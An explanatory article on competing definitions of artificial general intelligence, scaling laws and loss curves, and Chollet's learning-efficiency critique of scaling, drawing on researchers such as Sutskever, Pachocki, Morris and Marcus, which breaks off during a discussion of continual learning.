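# Development paths to artificial general intelligence and how evaluation shapes them

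## What AGI, a development path and an evaluation are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks, including writing, calculating, planning and learning an unfamiliar trade. Several of the largest AI companies name it as their goal, but researchers disagree about how to reach it. Some expect large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, to become AGI as developers add computing power and data. Others expect AGI to need a system that learns from far fewer examples, models the physical world, learns by acting, or combines parts that people have designed. Researchers also disagree about how to test for AGI. This dispute is hard to separate from the first, because researchers who trust different tests judge different approaches to be making progress.

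Mark Gubrud first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Many who adopted the term were dissatisfied with narrow systems such as IBM's Deep Blue, which had beaten the world chess champion but could do nothing else. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American, for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, that "AGI" was an attempt to return to the field's original aim of broadly capable machines. Robots kept failing at physical tasks such as doing laundry and turning doorknobs, and according to Mitchell, the common definitions of AGI narrowed, first to cognitive tasks and then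 to tasks a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

### What would count as AGI

Jensen Huang of NVIDIA and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI was here, but neither defined it, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. Many definitions exist, and most of the well-known ones concern work done, performance across many tasks, or learning.

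OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restated the company's mission without offering a new definition, so the charter's still stands. The definition is attractive because economic value provides a way to measure AGI, but *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) identifies two problems with it. Some abilities that most people would call intelligent, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price. And a system creates economic value only when somebody uses it, so a law that kept AI out of medicine would count against a system that could practise medicine well. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) cites leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI used a cruder financial measure, tying the declaration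 of AGI to $100 billion in profits.

Morris and her colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, instead proposed a grid that rates systems on performance and generality. They measure performance against adults who have the relevant skill. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of those adults, "Expert" the 90th, "Exceptional" the 99th and "Superhuman" better than everyone, while "Emerging" covers systems about as good as an unskilled person. Generality is the breadth of tasks on which a system reaches a given level. A Competent AGI has to equal the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues match OpenAI's definition to Exceptional AGI and think many of the others best fit Competent AGI. They deliberately leave open which tasks to include and what share of them a system must pass. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object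 that the grid has only two columns, narrow and general, and propose five degrees of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents both versions. Other researchers compare systems with people on each ability separately. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, used a well-educated adult as the standard, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

The remaining definitions put learning first. The roboticist Murray Shanahan wrote in 2015 of an AI that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) goes further and defines intelligence itself as the efficiency of learning, meaning how much skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left to start SSI, argued for the importance of learning in an interview that Patel published as *We're moving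 from the age of scaling to the age of research*. If AGI means a finished mind that already does everything, he argued, then a human is not an AGI, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and make up for it by learning as they go. He would rather aim for something like a very bright fifteen-year-old whom an employer can send off to become a programmer or a doctor.

### Two imaginary systems

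A thought experiment shows how much these criteria differ. In it, a remote job is one that a person can do entirely through a computer.

System A does every remote job that exists today better than experienced workers, because its developers trained it on each job separately, with as many examples and practice runs as that took. System B can do none of these jobs at release, but it can learn any one of them in a week well enough to outperform experienced workers, given the instructions and number of attempts a new employee would get.

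By OpenAI's criterion, A is AGI if remote work makes up most economically valuable work, which it may not. Ethan Mollick, who used a similar definition limited to computer work in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, conceded that it leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. B is not AGI on release day because it doesn't yet outperform anyone at anything. One copy of B would need about nineteen years to learn a thousand occupations in turn, and would have to avoid forgetting the earlier ones. A thousand copies learning one occupation each would need a week, and if they could merge what they had learned, as Patel suggested to Sutskever, the result would look much like A.

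The verdict under "Levels of AGI" is less clear. A performs at about the 99th percentile on a very wide range of tasks, but the list of tasks also includes learning new skills, and nothing in the description of A implies that it can do that. Morris and colleagues call this ability essential to generality, but they leave open whether a system must pass such tasks to earn a given level. They also want testers to keep adding new tasks, and A would fail a newly invented one until its developers retrained it. B passes the learning tasks easily, but whether it reaches Competent depends on what else it can do untrained. It might resemble a clever school-leaver, who has no profession but can still read a contract or plan a journey. If it doesn't, B falls short of Competent AGI on release day even though it fully meets Shanahan's definition, which Morris and colleagues place at that level. They do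 ask evaluators to consider "potential", but by that they mean what a system can already do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, and not what it could soon learn to do.

If the criterion is learning any skill as efficiently as a person, B meets it and A probably does not. A's case is uncertain because the description doesn't include how much time and how many examples each round of training took. If the developers needed only a week and as many examples as a human trainee would for each job, A and its developers together would behave like B, and the only remaining difference would be that B learns without developers. If each job took a million graded attempts, A's skill would be what Chollet calls "bought", and its long list of jobs would be little evidence of how it would do at the next one. So the disagreement is largely about how much time and data it takes to add one more job, and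 who has to do that work.

Choosing a criterion for AGI tends to favour a particular path and test. The charter's criterion suggests testing systems on a large sample of paid work and training them on more kinds of work, which today's companies know how to do. A criterion based on learning efficiency suggests testing them on unfamiliar tasks with little experience allowed, and training on more jobs then seems to avoid the problem. Fletcher and Khan observe something similar in the companies' own definitions, where the framing affects what observers measure, what the company prioritises and what it can postpone. But someone can accept the learning criterion and still back scaling, because they think larger models are better at picking up a task from a few examples. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig cited that ability in 2023 when they argued that language models were already AGI.

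### How developers make and run a frontier model

The first stage is pretraining. Developers take a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers (parameters, hundreds of billions of them in a large model), and run an enormous body of text through it. At each point the network gives a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that might come next. A training procedure then nudges the parameters so that the token that really did come next would have received a higher probability. The standard score is the loss, or log-perplexity:

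loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i | the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the network gave to the correct token. A lower loss is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one in a hundred would have a loss of about 4.6. Sutskever says the great convenience of pretraining is that nobody has to think hard about which data to use, because they use all of it. He adds that the supply of data is finite.

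A pretrained network can continue any text plausibly, but that does not make it a useful assistant. Post-training is everything that developers do to the network after pretraining. At first this mostly meant that people rated the model's answers and developers adjusted it towards the ones they liked. Increasingly, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error from a reward, on tasks with answers that a program can check, such as coding problems and mathematical proofs. The model makes an attempt that may take many thousands of steps, the program grades the final result, and developers use that grade to adjust the parameters for every step. Sutskever points out that, in the simplest version, the model learns nothing from a long task until it has produced a complete solution. Developers also have to decide what the model should practise on, which they did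 not have to do in pretraining. System A is roughly what they would get by extending post-training to every remote job.

Then the developers freeze the parameters and release the model. The model can still improve its answers by reasoning when someone uses it. It writes out long intermediate working, trying and dropping approaches before it replies. Longer reasoning takes more computing power and often gives a better answer, so a developer can put computing power into training or into use.

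The last piece is the harness, the software around the model that manages its memory, tools and turns during a task. When the model's output contains a request to run a program or open a web page, the harness carries it out and returns the result. It can also save notes between sessions, which matters because the model's frozen parameters don't record earlier sessions. Burnell and colleagues argue for testing the whole system, including the harness, because that is what people use and because outsiders often cannot separate the parts. They admit that the same model then counts as more intelligent with a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator. The harness can have a large effect on scores. AGI Society reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles without instructions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness of ARC Prize,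 the organisation behind the test, and 99.9% with an adapter that kept the model's reasoning state from one request to the next.

### Benchmarks and saturation

An evaluation is any procedure for finding out what a system can do. Human judges can rate its answers, engineers can inspect its program, or the system can play against an opponent. Most arguments about AGI rely on a fourth kind, the benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Benchmarks became popular because, as Chollet notes, they are easy to rerun and every system faces the same questions.

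A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Whether a model is close to saturating a benchmark can depend on the harness. On the same puzzles, Astra scored 99.9% with one harness, which leaves almost no room for a better system to score higher, and 62.7% with another, which leaves plenty. Saturation also doesn't establish that a system is AGI. Saturating a test of professional work would be a good result for system A's developers, but they would learn almost nothing from it about whether they had built system B.

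### The rival paths, and two claims about them

A development path is a choice of architecture, training signal and data pursued as the way to AGI. Scaling means improving a system mainly by adding compute, data and parameters within one general method. Sutskever's SSI pursues efficient and continual learning, in which a system needs few examples and keeps learning after release without losing earlier skills. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, founded AMI Labs to build world models, which predict how a situation will change, in particular after an action. David Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, where he wants systems to learn from their own experience through trial and error (reinforcement learning), without imitating human data. Other researchers want to design systems that combine different parts. For example, Yuan Cao's Unreasonable Labs joins language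 models to explicit symbols and procedures. In practice the paths overlap. Frontier language models are already trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, and DeepMind builds world models as well as chatbots.

Critics of scaling tend to conflate the claim that no amount of scaling can reach AGI with the claim that a different path would get there sooner. LeCun's remark that "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" is a claim of the first kind, though the word "just" limits it to scaling alone. Sutskever thinks that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. This is a weaker claim than it sounds, because it is a judgement about returns on investment. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, thinks existing techniques might be enough with some innovation, but he puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at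 roughly 50%. The publication Transformer, which quotes him in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, adds that language models may reach AGI before any of the alternatives matures.

Neither claim implies the other. Scaling might be incapable of reaching AGI while every rival path also fails or takes a century. Or it might be capable of reaching AGI but be the slow, expensive way. The two claims also need different evidence. To show that scaling cannot reach AGI, a critic has to argue that some specific ability stays out of reach at any size, and one scaled system that met the agreed criterion would refute the claim. Showing that another path would be sooner means comparing rates of progress, which requires a rival that exists in working form. There is little to compare yet. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that today's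 general-purpose world models are roughly equivalent to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. The claim that scaling cannot reach AGI is also ambiguous, as Sutskever himself points out. If developers find a quite different way to train models and then apply a lot of computing power to it, it is unclear whether that still counts as scaling.

AI research is largely a remote job, so if system A could do every remote job, it could in principle work out how to build system B. Someone convinced that scaling alone will never produce an efficient learner might therefore still expect scaling to be the quickest way to get one.

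## The argument that scaling leads to AGI

Few people who expect scaling to produce AGI claim to have a theory of why it should. They rely on a trend that has lasted for years and on the abilities that have turned up along the way. As a list of premises, the argument is:

1. A language model's loss falls predictably as developers add parameters, data and computing power.
2. As the loss falls, the model gains a broad range of abilities, many of which nobody foresaw.
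3. Developers can scale the training and use of models far enough to reach the abilities that AGI requires.
4. So scaling leads to AGI.

*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents the dispute as a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic. The believer thinks the argument doesn't need a theory of why scaling works, because engineers had steam engines a century before anyone fully understood thermodynamics. But those engineers already had a working engine, whereas the scaling argument extrapolates from a trend to a system that, by the stricter definitions of AGI, nobody has built.

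### How loss depends on size and data

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that the loss of a language model follows a power law in the size of the model, the size of the dataset and the amount of compute. A common way to write such a scaling law is:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. Researchers find the constants A, B, a and b by fitting the formula to many smaller training runs. The term A/N^a is the loss due to the model being too small, and B/D^b is the loss due to training it on too little data. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure what name a novelist will give to the next character.

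Suppose that a and b are both 0.3, which is close to what researchers at DeepMind fitted in 2022. Ten times as many parameters then cut A/N^a roughly in half, because 10^0.3 is about 2, and ten times as much data does the same to B/D^b. Training compute grows roughly with N times D, so a developer can predict that halving the distance between the loss and E will take about a hundred times as much compute, and that halving it again will take another hundredfold increase.

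Developers rely on this predictability. As Patel's believer points out, OpenAI said it had forecast GPT-4's performance from models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. Jared Kaplan, who worked on the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) also published Anthropic's loss curve, which falls over time as OpenAI's does.

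The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has objected since 2022 that scaling laws are only observations and might stop holding, as Moore's law arguably began to do after decades of steady progress in computer chips. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, quotes Microsoft's Satya Nadella making the same comparison. A defender of scaling can accept the comparison and reply that people who bet on Moore's law did well for a long time, though it also was never a law of physics.

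A more practical worry is that a fitted curve describes only one training recipe. A developer can use it to predict the effect of scaling up that recipe, but a new technique that improves a small model may not improve a large one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, OpenAI made changes to pretraining that worked in smaller models but not in larger ones.

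### The Bitter Lesson

Defenders of scaling also appeal to the history of AI. In 2019 Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, published an essay called "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that for seventy years AI researchers had made the same mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but search and learning, which are more general methods and could use more computation, later outperformed those programs. Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He called the lesson bitter because researchers want their understanding of a problem to matter more than it does.

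Transformer recounts how researchers in the 1970s built medical programs by asking doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turning the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. This approach missed anything the doctors couldn't put into words. A system that learns from examples can pick up such knowledge without anyone stating it.

The Bitter Lesson is good evidence against designing intelligence by hand, but it doesn't favour language models over other systems that learn. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which beat the leading chess program Stockfish without studying any human games, is as clear an example of the lesson as GPT-4. It encourages people like David Silver, who want to do without human data. Sutton's history also compares methods with each other, showing that general ones beat hand-built ones at chess, but this doesn't imply that a general method will reach AGI with the computation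 people can afford.

### What has appeared as the loss fell

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its best models, which AI companies rarely do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave figures for its models from GPT-3.5 onwards, measured after pretraining. OpenAI took the test data from its internal codebase and kept them out of the training data, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

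| Log-perplexity | Model | Abilities that Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | making good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | later models | "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | a model that OpenAI tried on open mathematical problems | answers to long-standing questions, one after another |
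| 0.68 to 0.7 | models still to come | further abilities that he cannot name |

Small differences between these losses become large over a long text, because the probabilities of the tokens multiply. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual for a loss, then e^(−loss) is the typical probability (the geometric mean) of the correct token. It is about 40% at a loss of 0.91 and 47% at 0.76. Over 100 tokens, the difference of 0.15 per token adds up to 15, so the better model gives a typical 100-token passage of OpenAI's code a probability e^15, or about 3.3 million, times as high. GPT-4 had already learned the syntax of the common programming languages, so much of this improvement presumably comes from better predictions of what a piece of code is supposed to do.

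Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor. Better prediction allows better compression, because a program can store a token in about −log₂(p) bits if the model gave it probability p. Storing a token takes about 1.3 bits on average with GPT-4 and about 1.1 with the model whose loss is 0.76.

Patel's believer argues that better compression should bring abilities such as proving theorems, because a model can predict some texts well only if it has learned what they are about. Predicting the next paragraph of *The Selfish Gene* requires some understanding of evolution from the gene's point of view, and the shortest encoding of a physics textbook would use the physics. The sceptic replies that producing a compression is different from having one. Einstein was intelligent because he could come up with relativity, and being given the finished theory would not have made him more intelligent.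 Today's students know far more physics than Plato did, but they are not necessarily cleverer. In a language model, the training procedure produces the compression, and the finished model is the result.

How much this matters depends on the criterion for AGI. If AGI means doing most paid work, a system with enough knowledge may qualify however it acquired that knowledge. If it means learning new skills efficiently, the sceptic has found a real gap in the argument. GPT-3 partly fills that gap, because it could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt even though nobody had trained it specifically to learn that way.

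Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He offers this as a reason to expect more surprises, and the last few surprises make it a decent reason. But it also weakens the argument that scaling leads to AGI. Developers can forecast the loss but not which abilities will appear at a given loss, so the curve doesn't show that AGI will arrive at 0.68, 0.6, or any value above E.

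Nobody knows the value of E for OpenAI's data either. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly near this floor, while smaller gains bring larger leaps in intelligence. He may be right, but a flattening curve would then be hard to interpret, because it could come from a model nearing the floor and becoming much more intelligent, or from a method that has run out of improvements. By the scaling law, gains near the floor also take the most compute.

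### Better models without lower loss

OpenAI's loss hardly changed for almost three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the published graph puts GPT-5.2 close to GPT-4, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and from the shift to models that reason before answering. This is a serious problem for treating loss as the measure of progress, and Pachocki himself acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its loss.

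The main exception during those years was GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI developed under the name Orion. According to Mowshowitz, it scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. Yet it made little impression, and it was slower and more expensive than GPT-4o, as The Decoder reports. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, started from GPT-4o and did much better. So at that time, reasoning training on a fairly ordinary base model achieved more than a lower loss did without reasoning training. The comparison is not entirely fair to GPT-4.5, because its price alone would have put people off.

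Marcus wrote in February 2025 that pure scaling had failed. OpenAI's own graph partly supports him for the company's pretraining in that period. But whatever had held pretraining back proved temporary. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and Mowshowitz calls the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap, with an unreleased internal model further ahead still.

Pachocki's explanation for the flat years is that pretraining creates a model's abilities and later techniques draw them out. GPT-4 could already make some use of step-by-step reasoning, and OpenAI then developed post-training that brought this out fully. If he is right, the progress of 2024 and 2025 came from abilities that pretraining had already created, and such progress should eventually run out unless the loss falls again.

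Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much models improve without any change in loss. He used 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, all of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. He measured the loss of each model's underlying base model on text and code newer than its training data, and corrected for differences in tokens. He then fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from that loss and the model's release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. That is 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the total rate for the best open-weight models, which improved by 13.3 points a year.

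Roughly half of recent progress among these models seems to have come from something other than lower loss. Ivanov doubts that this figure applies directly to the closed models of OpenAI or Anthropic. The two sources of progress may also not be independent, because the same post-training probably improves a better base model more. And a linear formula can't show whether the gains at fixed loss are starting to run out, as Pachocki's explanation suggests they would.

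### How far to trust the loss figures

Loss per token depends on how a developer cuts text into tokens. Suppose one model cuts a 1,000-character file into 250 tokens and has a loss of 0.90 per token, for a total loss of 225. Another cuts the same file into 300 tokens and has a loss of 0.80 per token, for a total of 240. The second model is worse at predicting the file despite its lower loss per token.

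*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* compared 19 models from five families and found that differences in tokenization could shift perplexity by up to 21.6%. By comparison, the fall in OpenAI's loss from 0.91 to 0.76 lowers perplexity by about 14%. Comparisons between companies are therefore risky. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its loss per token look better. Researchers can use Kaplan's curve to confirm that loss is falling at a second company, but not to determine which company has the better base model.

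Even OpenAI's own series may have this problem, because GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this. The newer method has a larger vocabulary and tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. Without a correction, the later models would look worse than they are, and some of the flat stretch would be an artefact of the change.

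The choice of test data could distort the graph in the other direction, by exaggerating recent progress. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement, partly because OpenAI measures loss on code and its recent models have trained more heavily on code. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but he notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. Ivanov's results are mildly reassuring, because his measurements of loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture agreed closely across the open-weight models. OpenAI could do more to answer the question by publishing the same series on ordinary text, corrected for tokens.

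Averages of this kind are also limited, because a model with a lower loss can make more mistakes. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove mathematically in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that perplexity can be an unsuitable guide for choosing between models. As a toy example, suppose one model always gives the correct token a probability of 40% and some wrong token 60%. Its loss is 0.92, and its first choice is always wrong. Another model gives the correct token 99% half the time and 10% the other half. Its loss is higher, at 1.16, yet its first choice is right at least half the time. Real models from one developer are unlikely to differ this oddly, and loss has been a useful guide in practice. But small differences in loss between dissimilar models deserve little weight.

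### Whether developers can scale far enough

Under the scaling law, if the amount of data D stops growing, the loss can't fall below E + B/D^b, however large the model becomes or however much computing power is used to train it. In 2023, Patel's sceptic roughly extrapolated that an AI reliable enough to write a scientific paper would need about 10^35 arithmetic operations of training, and that using that much compute well would require 100,000 times more data than seemed to exist. A few twofold improvements in data efficiency would make little difference to a shortfall of that size. The Decoder reported that by 2025 OpenAI was running short of high-quality web data.

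Patel's believer expected models to help generate their own training data. Once a model solves a hard problem one time in a hundred, developers can reward the successful attempt, and soon it succeeds ten times in a hundred, then ninety, and they move on to harder problems. The sceptic objected that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning could add to a model's underlying abilities, which was a strong reply at the time. Since then, this kind of training on tasks with checkable answers has produced much of the progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, as Transformer notes. People still dispute how much of that progress came from new abilities and how much from drawing out abilities the models already had.

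*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that computation can create information that a learner with limited computing power can use. On this view, a model could learn something new from data that a computer made out of what it already had, even though classical information theory holds that processing data can't add information to it. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page and every fact about good play follows from them, but no person or machine can learn those facts just by reading the rules. AlphaZero's games against itself turned some of them into something that a neural network could learn.

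Marcus objected in 2025 that the new reasoning models had mostly shown their skill in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate and verify large amounts of data, and that this approach was unlikely to work as well in the open-ended real world. Later results in mathematics don't answer his objection, because he expected the method to work there. A better answer would be evidence that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also improves a model at tasks that can't be checked automatically.

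Money limits scaling less strictly. Patel's believer estimated in 2023 that developers could scale up GPT-4 by a factor of 10,000 before spending 1% of world GDP. With the exponents used above, that would shrink the gap between the loss and E to a quarter of its original size. Nobody knows what abilities such a model would have, or whether they would amount to AGI. The believer also expected better algorithms and hardware to help as much as increasing spending by many orders of magnitude. If so, developers could reach the same loss for far less money.

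### What "scaling" now covers

In 2020, scaling enthusiasts fairly clearly meant training larger models on more text with more compute. Developers now also scale reinforcement learning and the time a model spends reasoning. Fast Company's *How OpenAI's Jerry Tworek found a new way forward* quotes Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on o1, describing the landscape in 2024 as "much more multidimensional", with several different things to scale. OpenAI also concedes that new algorithms can make it harder to distinguish one phase of training from the next.

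New algorithms make the label even harder to apply. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in its loss during 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. The published figures don't show how much of the improvement came from bigger training runs and how much from better ideas. In the scaling law, bigger runs increase N and D, while better ideas change the constants. If most of the improvement came from changes in the constants, then the graph that looks like the best evidence for scaling largely shows the effect of new ideas. Pachocki expects many more pretraining advances as soon as 2027, with AI systems helping to find them.

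One could define scaling more broadly, to include any method that improves mainly by using more computation. Sutton's lesson would still apply, and the claim that scaling leads to AGI would become much more plausible. But it would also be much less informative, because people who disagree about almost everything that matters for the choice of path could all accept it. Silver's plan would count as scaling, and so would LeCun's world models if they improved with size.

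The narrow version, in which larger pretraining runs are enough by themselves, fits the record badly, since OpenAI got from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 with hardly any change in loss. Most developers act on an intermediate version, in which they keep the pretrained language model as the base and spend more on every stage of making and running it. This version is specific enough for evidence to disprove it, and it has held up well so far. But for it to produce system B from the earlier thought experiment, and not just system A, training on many tasks would have to make the next task easier to learn.

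### Who accepts the argument

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed researchers for a report published in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Brodsky writes in *Beyond big models*, an article for IBM, that most of them believe deep learning alone isn't enough. That claim is stronger than the survey result, because someone can doubt current approaches and still expect deep learning to succeed with a new kind of neural network. LeCun holds roughly this position.

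The survey is hard to check against later events because the approaches that were current in early 2025 have changed. Francesca Rossi, a past president of AAAI, told Brodsky at the time that some models could solve problems at the level of a gold medal in the mathematical Olympiad and still fail at simple arithmetic. By late 2026 OpenAI was reporting answers to long-standing open questions in mathematics. Anyone who had expected the methods of early 2025 to stall at competition problems was wrong. But a respondent who answered "unlikely" can fairly point out that developers did more than scale up existing approaches, and that a system can progress in mathematics and still fail at other things AGI requires.

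Sutskever, who helped start the enthusiasm for scale, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He says it is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". His main reason is that models generalise much worse than people do. He doesn't propose giving up large amounts of compute, so he disagrees with the scaling companies mostly about whether they are scaling the right method.

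Patel put 70% on reaching AGI by 2040 through scaling together with algorithmic progress and better hardware, and 30% on the sceptic being right about language models and anything like them. Hassabis gave roughly even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing. That is a different question, because Patel's 70% allows for new algorithms, including some that Hassabis might call big ideas. Neither of them is relying on larger training runs alone, and OpenAI doesn't seem to be either. It recently hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to look for new architectures.

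## The argument that intelligence is learning efficiency

Many critics of scaling doubt that training a model on more tasks makes new tasks much easier for it to learn. Their argument draws heavily on a distinction between intelligence and skill that the AI researcher François Chollet made in 2019.

### How developers can buy skill

Chollet regards skill as a product of intelligence, but developers can also produce it in two other ways. They can write their own knowledge of a task into the system, as IBM's engineers did with chess, or they can train the system so extensively that nearly every situation in the test resembles one from its training.

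So Chollet compares the skill a system reaches with what it needed to get there. In simplified form:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

The full formula also weights each task by how much people value it. Chollet defines the other terms relative to the task's solution, the shortest program that does the task well enough. Priors are the share of the solution that the system contained before it began to practise. Experience is the relevant new information that practice offered the system, also as a share of the solution. Generalization difficulty is the share still missing after combining the system's starting knowledge with the simplest program that handles the practice perfectly. If that program would also pass the test, the difficulty is zero, and the task adds nothing to the system's intelligence score, however well the system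 performs.

One of Chollet's examples uses labelled points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The rule "positive numbers are true" is very short and fits both points, but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have labelled it correctly. This complicates Pachocki's view of pretraining as compression, because the shortest summary of past data can leave out what a learner needs later. Pachocki could reply that a compressor of enough varied text has to keep most of what matters.

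Suppose that two learners reach the same skill at a task whose solution is 100 bits long. Both start with 20 of those bits, practice can supply another 40, and they have to work out the last 40 themselves. Each practice situation offers 4 bits. The fast learner absorbs them immediately and finishes after 10 situations, so its experience is 0.4. The slow learner has to see the same information ten times to absorb it, so it needs 100 situations and its experience is 4.0. If skill is 1, the fast learner scores 0.4/(0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.67, and the slow one scores 0.4/(0.2 + 4.0), or about 0.10. Going through the other 90 situations would not lower the fast learner's score, because they would contain nothing new for it.

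Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real model, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. People who make the argument count games, hours or words instead. These counts can mislead because they include information that is irrelevant to the task, which Chollet's formula ignores. Most of the text in a training run is irrelevant to any particular task.

Chollet also distinguishes the learner from what it produces. In his terms, a training algorithm is the intelligent system, and the network it outputs is a "skill program", a frozen version of what the algorithm learned. By this definition, the intelligence in ChatGPT's case would belong to OpenAI's training process and not to the model people talk to, unless the model can learn something new during a conversation.

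### The argument and its versions

The case against scaling then goes as follows:

1. General intelligence is the ability to learn new things efficiently, or at least requires it.
2. Current models learn inefficiently, and they stop learning when their developers freeze the parameters.
3. More scale gives a model more skills without repairing either fault.
4. So AGI needs another method.

One can accept the rest of the argument without defining intelligence as learning efficiency. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Chollet himself offers his definition as a useful guide for research and says that others may be valid. The argument needs only the weaker claim that an AGI must be able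 to learn efficiently. Someone who defines AGI by economic value can seemingly reject even that claim, because system A does every remote job without learning anything new.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answers this in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argues that developers can't automate even one job by training a model on a fixed set of skills, because workers do a hundred things a day that need judgement and knowledge picked up on the job, and these differ between workers and from day to day. If he is right, a system that couldn't learn would never become system A, and the economic criterion would require learning after all. But it doesn't follow that what the system learns has to last. A well-trained model might handle an unfamiliar day by reading the relevant emails and reasoning about them, much as a good temporary worker does.

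AI companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, a copy of the same essay, argues that if models will soon learn on the job, this training is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent. The first claim seems too strong. Even if models could learn Excel on the job, a company might reasonably teach them beforehand so that a million customers wouldn't have to wait while they learned.

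Sutskever's version rests on his view that models generalize much worse than people. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and learns every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does well, and Sutskever expects that student to have the better career.

Patel and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, put more weight on continual learning. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) called its absence a huge bottleneck. He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools for the Dwarkesh Podcast with language models, and concluded that big companies hold back from using the models because it is hard to get humanlike labour out of them, not because managers are too cautious. In an October 2025 interview quoted by Simon Willison, a software developer, Karpathy said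 he wants an agent to be like an employee or intern. He said agents couldn't yet do that work, partly because people can't tell them something once and expect them to remember it.

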